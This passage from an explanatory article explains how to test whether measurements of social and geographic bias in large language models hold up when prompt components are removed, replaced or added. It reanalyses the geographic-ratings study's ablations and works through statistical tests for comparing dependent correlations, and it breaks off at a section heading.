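# Sensitivity analyses for measuring bias in large language model outputs

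## What a sensitivity analysis of a bias measurement tests

A bias audit of a large language model compares the model's outputs across prompts that signal different social groups or places. An auditor might submit one job application twice, under a name common among White Americans and under a name common among Black Americans, and compare the two scores. A sensitivity analysis repeats that comparison after changing some other part of the prompt, such as removing the address or rewording the instruction. If the difference between the two scores shrinks, disappears or changes sign rather than staying about the same, the finding depends on that part of the prompt.

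Published audits disagree often enough to make sensitivity analysis worthwhile. Two audits of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, found opposite biases. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) gave the model real applications for teaching jobs at a Texas school district, with the names and pronouns altered, and had it score each candidate from 1 to 5. It scored women moderately higher than men, and minority candidates moderately higher than White ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave it invented applications for entry-level jobs and had it answer yes or no. It favoured men and White-sounding names. The two teams used different applicants, names and answer formats, and quite possibly different releases of the model, so it is impossible to tell which difference reversed the result. In *The Audit Decides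 the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) criticise the wider literature for the same problem, because comparing studies that differ in models, materials, cues and measures all at once cannot isolate the effect of any one choice. A sensitivity analysis varies such choices separately within a single audit.

### From employers to models

The method is older than language models. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually four per advertisement. They randomly assigned distinctively White names to half the résumés and distinctively African-American names to the other half. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with White names and 6.45 percent of those with African-American names.

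Earlier studies had sent matched pairs of actors to interviews. Critics objected that no two people match in every respect an employer might notice, and that the actors knew what the study was for. Paper résumés avoided both objections but introduced another problem, which audits of language models have inherited. A name on a résumé only suggests race, and some employers may not notice it or may not read it as intended.

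Bertrand and Mullainathan also assigned the home addresses at random. Applicants from wealthier or Whiter neighbourhoods got more callbacks, but a better address helped applicants with African-American names no more than those with White names. Comparing the gap between the names across addresses was in effect a sensitivity check, and the gap stayed much the same.

Nobody can send one employer the same résumé repeatedly under different names without revealing the experiment. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prestige over merit* that this limit doesn't apply to a model with no memory between requests. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, review identical manuscripts under 40 author names and four university affiliations, 50 times for each combination, and collected 402,500 responses across five separate review tasks. An auditor of a model can therefore see how one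 decision-maker treats the same application under each name. The auditor can also repeat the whole experiment with a line deleted, which was impossible with employers in Boston in 2001.

### A prompt in parts

Here is a made-up hiring prompt, shorter than most:

> You are screening applications for an office job. Rate this applicant from 1 (do not interview) to 5 (interview at once). Name: Emily Walsh. Address: 22 Alder Street, Boston. Experience: six years as an office administrator, fluent Spanish. Reply with the number only.

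It has five components.

| Prompt component | In this prompt | What a change to it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Screen for an office job, rate from 1 to 5 | Testing the measurement |
| Name | Emily Walsh | Measuring bias |
| Address | 22 Alder Street, Boston | Usually testing the measurement |
| Case details | Six years' experience, fluent Spanish | Testing the measurement |
| Answer format | The number only | Testing the measurement |

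The name here is the cue, the component meant to signal a group. The template is the fixed wording into which the auditor inserts names and cases. Real audits have much the same structure. Gao and colleagues prompted the model to act as a hiring manager, gave it the firm, job title, location and date of the posting, added the candidate's profile and asked for a single lowercase word. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) wrote 42 templates, put 40 names into each and ran every combination 100 times, for 168,000 responses.

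The auditor judges which components should make no difference to the decision, and others can dispute that judgement. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) divide each case into relevant features, such as qualifications and evidence, and irrelevant ones, including the applicant's name and the institution behind a credential. Many recruiters would consider the institution relevant. Addresses are also hard to classify, because a street can signal race or income about as well as a name can. One auditor might treat an address as a background detail, while another treats it as a cue to race or income.

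Now swap Emily Walsh for Lakisha Washington and leave everything else alone. The difference between the two ratings is the measurement of bias. To test that measurement, delete the address and swap the names again. Suppose the average ratings were 4.0 for Emily and 3.6 for Lakisha with the address in place, and come out at 3.5 and 3.1 without it. Every rating has dropped by half a point, but the gap was 0.4 and is still 0.4. Had both ratings come out at 3.5, the gap would have depended on the address. The quantity of interest is a difference between two differences,

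$$(3.5 - 3.1) - (4.0 - 3.6) = 0,$$

and the fall in the ratings themselves is beside the point.

Individual answers vary a good deal. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) put 200 stereotype statements to eight models through five equivalent questions, and the answer changed in 17.1 percent of the 1,600 pairings of model and statement. Some of those changes would have happened without any rewording. With three answers per pairing, 10.5 percent of pairings were unstable across different wordings and 6.3 percent across identical requests. The average gap may or may not hold steady when single answers vary, so the auditor has to compute it again to find out.

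### Three bias statistics

A bias statistic is the number an audit reports as its measure of bias. Most of the literature relies on three of these statistics, and the same change in a prompt can affect them differently. Suppose a model rates five applications, each under two names, and an employer interviews anyone rated 4 or 5.

| Application | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name | Interview? |
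|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | yes / no |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | no / yes |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | yes / yes |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | yes / no |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | no / no |

The gap between group means is the average output for one group minus the average for the other:

$$G = \bar{y}_W - \bar{y}_B$$

Here the formula gives 3.6 − 3.4 = 0.2 rating points. Applied to decisions, it compares three interviews out of five with two out of five, a gap of 20 percentage points. Both figures come from the same ten answers, but they use different readouts. A readout is the rule that turns a model's output into a number.

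The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes when the name does. If $f(x_i)$ is the decision on application $i$ and $f(x_i')$ the decision after the swap, then

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq f(x_i')],$$

where the bold 1 counts one for each case that satisfies the condition in brackets. Applications 1, 2 and 4 flip, so the rate is 3/5, or 60 percent.

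For yes-or-no decisions, we can calculate both statistics from two counts. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the White-sounding name gets a yes, and $c$ the number in which only the Black-sounding name does. Then the gap is $G = (b-c)/n$ and the flip rate is $F = (b+c)/n$. The flip rate includes every flip, while flips in opposite directions cancel in the gap.

Flips in opposite directions can cancel almost completely. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs through each of fourteen models. For GPT-3.5-turbo, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, which makes a gap of 2.12 points and a flip rate of 5.8 percent. For GPT-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025, $b$ was 1,382 and $c$ was 1,421, which makes a gap of −0.16 points, indistinguishable from zero, and a flip rate of 11.7 percent. That model approved only about 13 percent of candidates, so more than four in ten of its approvals under a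 White-sounding name turned into rejections under the Black-sounding one, and about as many rejections turned into approvals. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have concluded that names did not affect the model's decisions.

A model whose answers flip when the prompt names a different group may well be indifferent to the groups. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) stress in *Instability Floors* that a count of flipped answers doesn't record the direction of the flips, and that a model can also flip when the prompt hasn't changed, at a rate that serves as the audit's noise floor.

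Spearman's rank correlation suits audits with no pair of groups to compare. The auditor has the model rate many cases, often places, and checks whether the order of the ratings follows the order of an anchor variable, some outside quantity such as the infant survival rate. With no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a case's two ranks. (With ties, one computes the ordinary correlation coefficient on the ranks.) It runs from −1, for exactly opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. Suppose a model rates five places from 0 to 10 for the honesty of their residents.

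| Place | Rating | Infants surviving, per 1,000 | Rank by rating | Rank by survival | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 997 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 6.0 | 994 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 7.2 | 985 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| D | 3.5 | 968 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 4.4 | 951 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The squared differences sum to 4, so $\rho$ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024), the study behind this example, reports correlations with infant survival of up to 0.70.

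This statistic depends only on order, so a change to the prompt could squeeze every rating into the range from 5 to 6 and leave $\rho$ at 0.8, even though the model would now rate the places almost alike. Also, unlike the two versions of a job application, which differ only in the name, places with different survival rates differ in wealth, climate, language and much else, any of which might drive the ratings.

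### Removing, replacing and adding

An auditor who wants to test a bias statistic can do three things to a component.

Ablation means removing part of the prompt, such as an address, and measuring again. If the gap between Emily and Lakisha remains, the address wasn't necessary to produce it. The address may still have influenced the original result, since the rest of the prompt may carry the same information. Gaebler and colleagues found that models could still infer candidates' race and gender accurately after names and pronouns were removed.

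Substitution means replacing a component of the prompt with another of the same kind, such as one street or job with another. It shows whether a finding depends on the particular item used. The name swap that measures bias is also a substitution, but it changes the group being signaled. A substitution checks the measurement when the group signal stays the same, as when an auditor repeats the audit with new names for the same groups.

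Addition means adding something new, typically information or an instruction that a real user might supply. Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 what to offer for a used bicycle, and it suggested much lower opening offers when the seller had a Black-sounding name. When they added a published estimate of the bicycle's value, the offers became virtually identical. The original finding still holds, but only for prompts that leave the model to guess the bicycle's value.

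Gaebler and colleagues re-ran one hiring audit with several changes. In separate runs, they removed the interview transcripts and the step in which the model first summarises the candidate. They replaced the racially diverse Texas school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. They also added an instruction to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, and reworded the prompt four times by having GPT-4 translate it into a foreign language and back. The gaps between groups persisted under all of these changes.

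Ablation and substitution can lead to quite different conclusions about the same component. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) gave models matched candidate profiles with an elite Chilean surname, a common one, or no name. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max scored profiles with elite surnames 2.74 points below the nameless versions and those with common surnames 3.28 points below. The difference between elite and common surnames was negligible. An auditor who had only removed the name would have seen a clear effect and might have mistaken it for class bias, when the model was apparently marking candidates down for having any visible name. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, uses both operations. One version of each case swaps the patient's gender and first name, and another removes them but keeps the age, so that the loss of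 a clinically useful fact doesn't confound the comparison.

### The form of a robustness claim

"The result is robust" is an unfinished sentence. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, supply the missing parts. On their definition a target is robust to a modifier if changes to the modifier, within a stated domain, move the target by no more than a stated tolerance. They mostly discuss the predictive performance of machine-learning systems, but they allow almost anything to serve as the target. For an audit the target is the bias statistic, the modifier is a prompt component or several, and the domain is the list of changes. If $G_0$ is the gap under the original prompt and $G_m$ the gap after change $m$, the claim is that

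$$|G_m - G_0| \leq \alpha \quad \text{for every change } m \text{ in the domain } D,$$

with $\alpha$ as the tolerance.

Suppose the original gap is 0.40 and the tolerance is 0.15. The gap is 0.45 without the address, 0.30 for a different job, and 0.10 with a reworded instruction. The rewording moves the gap by 0.30, twice the tolerance, and since the claim covers every change in the domain, this one failure makes it false. The auditor can still say that the gap is robust to removing the address and changing the job, but sensitive to the wording. The auditor can also make the weaker claim that the gap keeps its sign, which all three results support. The auditor shouldn't choose the tolerance after seeing the results, because all three changes would have passed with a tolerance of 0.30.

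How much change to tolerate depends on the use. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), which applies the same scheme to the European Union's AI Act, calls for tighter limits where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions. Abdullah X set a limit in advance, but on the size of a gap rather than on a change in it. Any difference between elite and common surnames within 0.10 standard deviations would count as practically nil. Five of the eight models met that standard. The estimates for the other three were too imprecise or too close to the limit to tell.

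Few audits state all these parts, and restating a published claim in terms of them can make it narrower. In their abstract, Gaebler and colleagues call their pattern "largely robust" to changes in the application materials and in the framing of the task. The finding is that women and minority candidates score moderately higher. The domain is the list of removals, replacements, additions and rewordings above. The tolerance is informal. Across the rewordings, the effects varied only slightly more than expected from estimation error alone. The audit covered eight models, but the team ran these checks only on GPT-3.5.

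## Removing location details from a prompt: the geographic ratings study

*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, another 2024 audit, also ran its robustness checks only on GPT-3.5, and it reports the results in enough detail to reanalyze them. Rohin Manvi and four colleagues at Stanford University had language models rate places around the world for the intelligence, morality or attractiveness of their residents. Places with higher infant survival rates tended to get higher ratings. The team then removed location details from the prompt, one kind at a time, to see whether that correlation would hold.

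The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Google's Gemini Pro, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and Meta's Llama 2 70B. All five came out in 2023 and have long since been replaced by newer models, so the figures are out of date. Other researchers have since taken similar measurements on models from 2026.

### What the models saw

Each prompt opened with three sentences telling the model that the location had been chosen at random from all the populated places on Earth, that it should rate the location relative to all the others, and that it should reply only in the form "My answer is X.X". The location details came next. For one spot in midtown Manhattan, they were the latitude and longitude to five decimal places, an address running from the building's name up to "United States", and a list of ten nearby places with their distances and directions. The last line named a topic and a scale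 from 0.0 to 9.9. When the topic was population density, GPT-4 Turbo rated the Manhattan spot 9.5.

The block of location details came from *GeoLLM* (2023), for which the same five researchers and Gengchen Mai had fine-tuned models to predict quantities such as population density. The five didn't use fine-tuning in the bias audit because it might have introduced biases of its own. Without fine-tuning, the old prompt got very few answers, but the three opening sentences solved that problem.

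The team chose 2,000 locations, balancing where people live against even coverage of the globe. The topics included six with measured answers (infant mortality, population density, the share of built-up land, night-time lights, temperature and rainfall) and five sensitive judgements of the residents (likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic). For the sensitive judgements, the team argued that an unbiased model would give every place the same rating, rate places at random, or refuse to answer.

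The remaining five topics were controls that should have almost nothing to do with geography, such as residents' average body temperature and the flux of neutrinos from the sun. If the models had agreed on which countries get the most neutrinos, their agreement about morality might only have reflected a tendency to give certain countries high numbers. Manvi and colleagues mapped the models' average rankings. The control maps showed little agreement, but on the sensitive topics the models agreed in ranking much of Africa, parts of the Middle East and South Asia low, and North America, Europe, Australia and parts of East Asia high. This comparison was made by eye, and a correlation between the control ratings and infant survival would have been a more direct test, but the paper doesn't report one.

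### From ratings to a bias score

The team used two readouts. The first was the most probable rating, which they obtained by having the model always choose its most likely next token. The second was a probability-weighted average of the rating's first digit. If a model gives a 60 percent chance to a rating starting with 6 and a 40 percent chance to one starting with 7, the average is 6.4. Computing this average requires the model's probabilities, which the team had only for the two OpenAI models.

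The method used to extract a rating can greatly change the correlation. GPT-4 Turbo's morality ratings had a correlation of 0.10 with infant survival when the team took the most probable rating and 0.55 when they took the weighted average. For GPT-3.5, the two methods gave closer correlations of 0.45 and 0.52 for morality, and 0.62 and 0.70 for intelligence.

Infant survival, the anchor variable, stands in for socioeconomic conditions. It predicted the sensitive ratings better than population density, built-up land or night-time lights did. To capture how far apart the ratings are, and not only their order, the team also defined a bias score:

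$$B = \rho \times \text{MAD} \times a^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation with the anchor, MAD is the mean absolute deviation (the average distance of a rating from the model's mean rating), and $a$ is the answer rate, the share of prompts that the model answered with a rating. Squaring the answer rate gives a model extra credit for refusing.

Gemini Pro's score for morality was the highest in the study, at 0.63 × 1.23 × 1² ≈ 0.77. Mixtral's score for intelligence was 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.67² ≈ 0.19. If Mixtral had answered every prompt with the same correlation and spread, it would have scored 0.42, so refusals cut its score by more than half. Average scores over the five sensitive topics ranged from 0.09 for Llama 2 to 0.54 for Gemini Pro, with GPT-4 Turbo at 0.10.

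The score is the correlation multiplied by the mean absolute deviation, so it is close to zero when the ratings vary little, even if their ranking closely follows wealth. For example, even with the weighted readout, GPT-4 Turbo's morality ratings had a score of about 0.06, because the correlation was 0.55 but the mean absolute deviation was only 0.12.

### One detail at a time

In an appendix, Manvi and colleagues removed the coordinates, the nearby places and the address in turn. In a fourth version they cut the address down to its last two elements, the state and the country. The bias statistic for these ablations was the correlation alone, without the other two parts of the score. These are the results for GPT-3.5's most probable rating:

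| Prompt | Infant mortality | Population density | Likability | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| No coordinates | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| No nearby places | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| No address | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| State and country only in address | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The figures for infant mortality and population density show how well the ratings matched measured values, while those for likability and attractiveness show how closely the ratings followed infant survival. The link to infant survival is the evidence of bias.

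Removing the coordinates from the prompt had almost no effect. Removing the address reduced the attractiveness correlation by 32 percent and the likability correlation by 28 percent, and adding back the state and country restored both. The team concluded that the results are "likely robust to any similarly significant changes to the prompt".

They also printed the same ablations with the probability-weighted readout:

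| Prompt | Infant mortality | Population density | Likability | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| No coordinates | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| No nearby places | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| No address | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| State and country only in address | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The paper's discussion does not mention how much the results change when weighted averages replace the most probable ratings. With weighted averages, removing the address leaves attractiveness at 0.56 and lowers likability only from 0.49 to 0.48. Removing the nearby places, which had no effect on the most probable attractiveness ratings, lowers the weighted average for attractiveness from 0.56 to 0.45. For the same model and topic, an auditor with only the most probable ratings would conclude that the attractiveness finding depends on the address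 and not on the nearby places, while an auditor with only the weighted averages would conclude the opposite.

### Tied ratings as a possible reason

Manvi and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. One possible explanation is that many of the most probable ratings were tied, but this is only an inference.

Consider six made-up places, listed from the highest infant survival to the lowest, and a model that hesitates only between 6 and 7.

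| Place | Chance of a 7, with address | Most probable | Chance of a 7, no address | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 7 | 0.90 | 7 |
| B | 0.70 | 7 | 0.80 | 7 |
| C | 0.60 | 7 | 0.70 | 7 |
| D | 0.40 | 6 | 0.60 | 7 |
| E | 0.30 | 6 | 0.55 | 7 |
| F | 0.20 | 6 | 0.40 | 6 |

The weighted average rating is 6 plus the probability of a 7. It ranks the places in order of infant survival both with and without the address, so its correlation is 1. The most probable rating can only sort the places into two groups. With the address, three places get a 6 and three get a 7, and the correlation is 0.88. Without the address, the probability of a 7 is slightly higher everywhere, so five of the six places tie at 7 and the correlation drops to 0.65. The model's probabilities still rank the places in the same order, but the most probable rating no longer shows most of that ranking.

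This is plausible because GPT-3.5's ratings were close together on some topics. With the whole prompt, the mean absolute deviation of its most probable ratings was 0.24 for likability and 0.57 for attractiveness, against 2.38 for infant mortality and 1.53 for population density. The results for infant mortality and population density barely changed in either set of ablations, which is also consistent with this. Ties could also have hidden the effect of the nearby places. If removing the nearby places from the prompt reordered locations that shared a most probable rating, only the weighted average would have changed.

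A finer scale doesn't prevent ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score pairs of chatbot responses, one of which people had judged better. When they used the most probable score for each response, GPT-4o tied 17 percent of the pairs on a nine-point scale and 20 percent on a 99-point scale. On the tied pairs, averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, still matched the human judgment more than 70 percent of the time.

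Checking this explanation on the geographic data would require counting the ties before and after each removal. The paper reports neither the ties nor the spread of the ratings for the shortened prompts. Chance may also account for some of the difference.

### What stayed fixed

The ablations covered one of the five models and two of the five sensitive topics. They left out morality, work ethic and intelligence, the topic where GPT-3.5's correlation was highest. The three opening sentences, the names of the topics and the rating scale stayed the same. The paper gives neither confidence intervals nor the number of locations for these runs, so a reader can't tell whether chance could explain the fall from 0.50 to 0.34. Four removals may also be too few to support a claim about any similar change to the prompt.

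The team also did not remove two details at once, which leaves a gap because an address and a list of nearby places can each reveal the country. Their earlier paper, *GeoLLM*, shows how much removing details together can matter. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples and had it predict population density from various parts of the prompt. The figures are squared correlations with the measured values.

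| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| No coordinates | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| No address | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| No nearby places | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Nearby places only | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Address only | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Coordinates only | 0.22 | 0.00 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy stayed at 0.58 or higher when any single detail was removed, but removing both the address and the nearby places lowered it to 0.22. Llama 2 could not make useful predictions from coordinates alone. These scores measure accuracy after extra training, so they don't show how removing details together would have affected the bias correlations.

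Manvi and colleagues also tried different kinds of questions on the ChatGPT website, which then ran GPT-3.5. They asked whether to go to Africa or Europe for various purposes and insisted on a choice. ChatGPT chose Africa all 30 times for safaris, wildlife and deserts, but never in 50 requests about meeting likable, attractive, moral, intelligent or hard-working people. When they asked for lists of countries with traits such as welcoming or diligent neighbours, how often a country came up had a correlation of 0.56 with its infant survival. These small tests suggest that the bias wasn't limited to numerical ratings or to the long prompt.

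### The same locations with newer models

Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, tested some of the missing joint removals. They reused the 2,000 locations, the five sensitive topics and the bias score, and gave each model the coordinates alone, the address alone or the whole prompt. Their six models were decision models, which language-model developers have adapted to return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They calculated each model's rating as the average of all 100 possible ratings, weighted by probability.

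All six models gave lower ratings to places with worse socioeconomic conditions, on every sensitive topic and with every version of the prompt. For intelligence, KnowLine-31B's bias score was 0.75 with coordinates alone, 0.95 with the address alone and 0.84 with the whole prompt. GLiDE-27B's scores were 0.41, 0.50 and 0.45. For these two models, coordinates alone produced most of the measured bias. The scores are given here as positive numbers, but the originals are negative because the team used infant mortality as the anchor instead of survival.

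That may be because a model can roughly estimate how well off a region is from its coordinates. Given only these, the four decision models with downloadable weights ranked places by infant mortality with correlations of 0.81 to 0.84. Their correlations for population density were only about 0.35, since crowded and empty places can be a few kilometres apart.

The bias hasn't decreased in newer models, at least on this measure. With the whole prompt, five of the six had higher bias scores for intelligence than GPT-3.5's 0.33, and three exceeded Gemini Pro's 0.54. The older scores use the most probable ratings and the newer ones use weighted ratings, but this makes little difference for GPT-3.5, whose weighted ratings would give about 0.39. Wongso and colleagues also tested two of the general-purpose language models behind the decision models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.50 and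 0.73.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna rated almost every place about 5.0 for intelligence, so its bias score of 0.05 made it look like an exception. On a subset of 500 locations, with only the address in the prompt, its ratings still had a correlation of −0.62 with infant mortality, but a mean absolute deviation of 0.10 and an answer rate of 88 percent brought the score down. For Jev-1.14, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, the correlation was −0.90 and the score about 0.63. Most of the thirteenfold difference between the two scores comes from the spread of the ratings, not their order.

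The team also reworded the prompt for these two models. Jev's correlation barely changed when they rephrased the opening or the topics, shortened the scale to five points, or reversed it. GPT-6 Luna's correlation stayed negative in every version but one. When the prompt gave only the address and reversed the scale, the correlation was −0.01, and the model refused more than a third of the questions.

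### Smaller places and other measures

Coordinates affect the ratings much less when the places are close together. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, had seven models rate how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. Each prompt gave the neighbourhood's name, its coordinates or both. In Chicago, six of the models rated all the neighbourhoods almost identically when given only coordinates, with standard deviations of 0.13 points or less on a ten-point scale. With names, those models' standard deviations ranged from 0.20 to 1.67. The seventh, GPT-4o, varied its ratings more when given coordinates, with a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1.49 for names. Adding coordinates to a name hardly changed any model's ranking of the neighbourhoods.

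Nguyen and Lin also tried to separate the effect of a neighbourhood's racial or ethnic makeup on its ratings from the effect of its crime rate. They couldn't do so in Chicago, because recorded violent crime there rises too closely with the share of Black residents. In Los Angeles, they matched 28 pairs of neighbourhoods with similar crime rates but very different shares of Hispanic residents. When given the names, GPT-4o-mini rated the more Hispanic neighbourhood 1.19 points less safe on average, and the other six models showed gaps in the same direction. When given only coordinates, six of the seven models showed no gap distinguishable from zero. But the names also account for most of the ratings' relation to actual crime, so removing them isn't a remedy.

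An auditor who replaces a location in a prompt with a placeholder may get a different result from one who deletes it. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) added a user's country to requests that had nothing to do with geography and counted how often it turned up in the answer. For Llama 3.1-8B, the rate was 0.04 percent with no location in the prompt and 31.7 percent when both the system prompt and a user profile named a country. When the researchers kept both but replaced the country with "Unknown", the rate was 2.86 percent, about 70 times the baseline. In many cases the model treated the placeholder as a place, as in "the kingdom of Unknown".

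Other recent audits force a choice between places, which rules out ties. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million forced-choice questions between March and May 2025, such as whether Germany or Brazil has smarter people. They too found that the model favoured richer and Western places, from countries down to neighbourhoods. They note that a forced choice suppresses nuance. It also gives a model no credit for declining to compare. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ten models on 100 forced-choice prompts and reported bias scores from 9.5 for GPT-3.5 down to 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models with the highest scores kept naming a region even when told that the options were equivalent.

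The largest of these audits, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), covers companies and politicians as well as countries. The team wrote about 1,000 sentences for each task, each with a blank for the name and enough evidence to settle the answer. For example, a country whose funding claims collapse when its partners ask for proof is not credible, whether it is Sweden or Algeria. They filled the blanks with different names and measured how the probabilities of the answers shifted. With 16 models, three languages and four prompts, this produced 1.9 billion data points.

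Western industrialised countries had an average standardised score of 0.277, and countries of the Global South −0.053. The biases were largest in English, where the average deviation from zero across all names was 0.203, compared with 0.088 in Russian and 0.085 in Chinese, but the main patterns had the same direction in all three languages. Russia and China fared worse in their own languages than in English. Changing the prompt had less effect. Adding worked examples raised the average deviation from 0.074 to 0.092, and using numbers instead of words as answer labels raised it from 0.076 to 0.088. Neither change reversed the direction of the biases.

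Changing the task could reverse the sign of a country's average score. Israel averaged 0.149 on three of the tasks and −0.427 on the one about breaches of international law. The four prompts differed only in their worked examples and answer labels, so they tested a fairly narrow kind of stability. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in a sentence's wording can still shift their scores, and they tested only models with downloadable weights.

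## Testing whether a correlation has changed

When the address came out of the prompt, the correlation between GPT-3.5's attractiveness ratings and infant survival fell from 0.50 to 0.34. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* describes this as a 32 percent drop. One could also call it a drop of 0.16, or point out that the shared variance (the square of the correlation) fell from 25 percent to 12 percent, which is more than half. All three descriptions are correct, but they can make the same change look large or small, depending on where it starts:

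| Correlation | Absolute fall | Relative fall | Shared variance | Fall on Fisher's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.74 | 0.16 | 18% | 81% to 55% | 0.52 |
| 0.50 to 0.34 | 0.16 | 32% | 25% to 12% | 0.20 |
| 0.20 to 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% | 4% to 0.2% | 0.16 |

The bottom row has the largest relative fall in correlation but the smallest loss of shared variance, at 4 percentage points compared with 26 in the top row. Because an auditor can usually find a measure that makes a change look small, it is best to report both correlations and let readers calculate the change themselves.

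None of these figures accounts for chance. In a small enough sample of locations, a fall of 0.16 could result from which places happened to be included.

### Two correlations from the same places

The last column of the table uses Fisher's transformation,

$$z_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

Correlations near 1 or −1 vary less from sample to sample than correlations near zero, so a gap of 0.16 is stronger evidence of a change when the correlations are near 1 or −1. Fisher's z-transformation makes the standard error about $1/\sqrt{N-3}$ whatever the correlation, where $N$ is the number of independent observations. It converts correlations of 0.50 and 0.34 to 0.549 and 0.354, a difference of 0.195.

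Assume that the locations carry as much information as 100 independent ones. If the two correlations came from two separate samples of that size, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{2/97}$ = 0.144, and the test statistic would be

$$z = \frac{0.195}{0.144} = 1.36.$$

That is well short of 1.96, the usual 5 percent threshold, so the auditor would put the fall down to chance.

But this is the wrong test, because GPT-3.5 rated the same places both times and the anchor variable was also the same. If the sample happened to include many poor places that the model rates highly, both correlations would be low, and the difference between them would barely change. The formula for separate samples treats this shared sampling error as if it could have made the two correlations differ. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, call such correlations dependent, because they come from one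 sample, and overlapping, because they share a variable.

Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin (1992), in *Comparing Correlated Correlation Coefficients*, give a test for this case:

$$Z = (z_1 - z_2)\sqrt{\frac{N-3}{2(1-r_x)h}}, \qquad h = \frac{1-f\,\overline{r^2}}{1-\overline{r^2}}, \qquad f = \frac{1-r_x}{2(1-\overline{r^2})}$$

Here $r_x$ is the correlation between the ratings with the address and those without it, and $\overline{r^2}$ is the average of the two squared correlations. The value of $f$ is capped at 1.

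The geographic study doesn't report $r_x$, so assume 0.8. Then:

- $\overline{r^2}$ = (0.250 + 0.116) / 2 = 0.183
- $f$ = 0.2 / (2 × 0.817) = 0.122
- $h$ = (1 − 0.122 × 0.183) / 0.817 = 1.196
- $Z$ = 0.195 × √(97 / (2 × 0.2 × 1.196)) = 2.78

The same fall now looks quite unlikely to be due to chance (two-sided p-value of about 0.005). Under the same assumptions, Guang Yong Zou's method gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the fall of 0.05 to 0.28. So even if the fall is real, it could be anything from trivial to more than half of the original correlation.

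Both assumptions matter a great deal. This is how $Z$ varies with them:

| Effective number of locations | $r_x$ = 0.5 | $r_x$ = 0.8 | $r_x$ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.94 | 1.47 | 2.91 |
| 50 | 1.25 | 1.93 | 3.84 |
| 100 | 1.79 | 2.78 | 5.51 |
| 2,000 | 8.12 | 12.61 | 25.01 |

An auditor can calculate $r_x$ from the ratings, but a reader usually doesn't have them. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, notes that papers rarely report this correlation when they focus on the other two.

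Diedenhofen and Musch's free R package runs ten tests for overlapping correlations, including this one, and has a web interface for people who don't use R. In García‐Pérez's simulations, five of the ten produced too many or too few false alarms even with normally distributed data. The test of Meng and colleagues was among the five dependable ones, though García‐Pérez slightly prefers an older test by Williams, which gives $t$ = 2.89 here. None of the ten was reliable for every kind of non-normal data. The value of 2.78 is an approximation because ratings with many ties are not normally distributed and these formulas are for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations.

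### Why 2,000 places are not 2,000 observations

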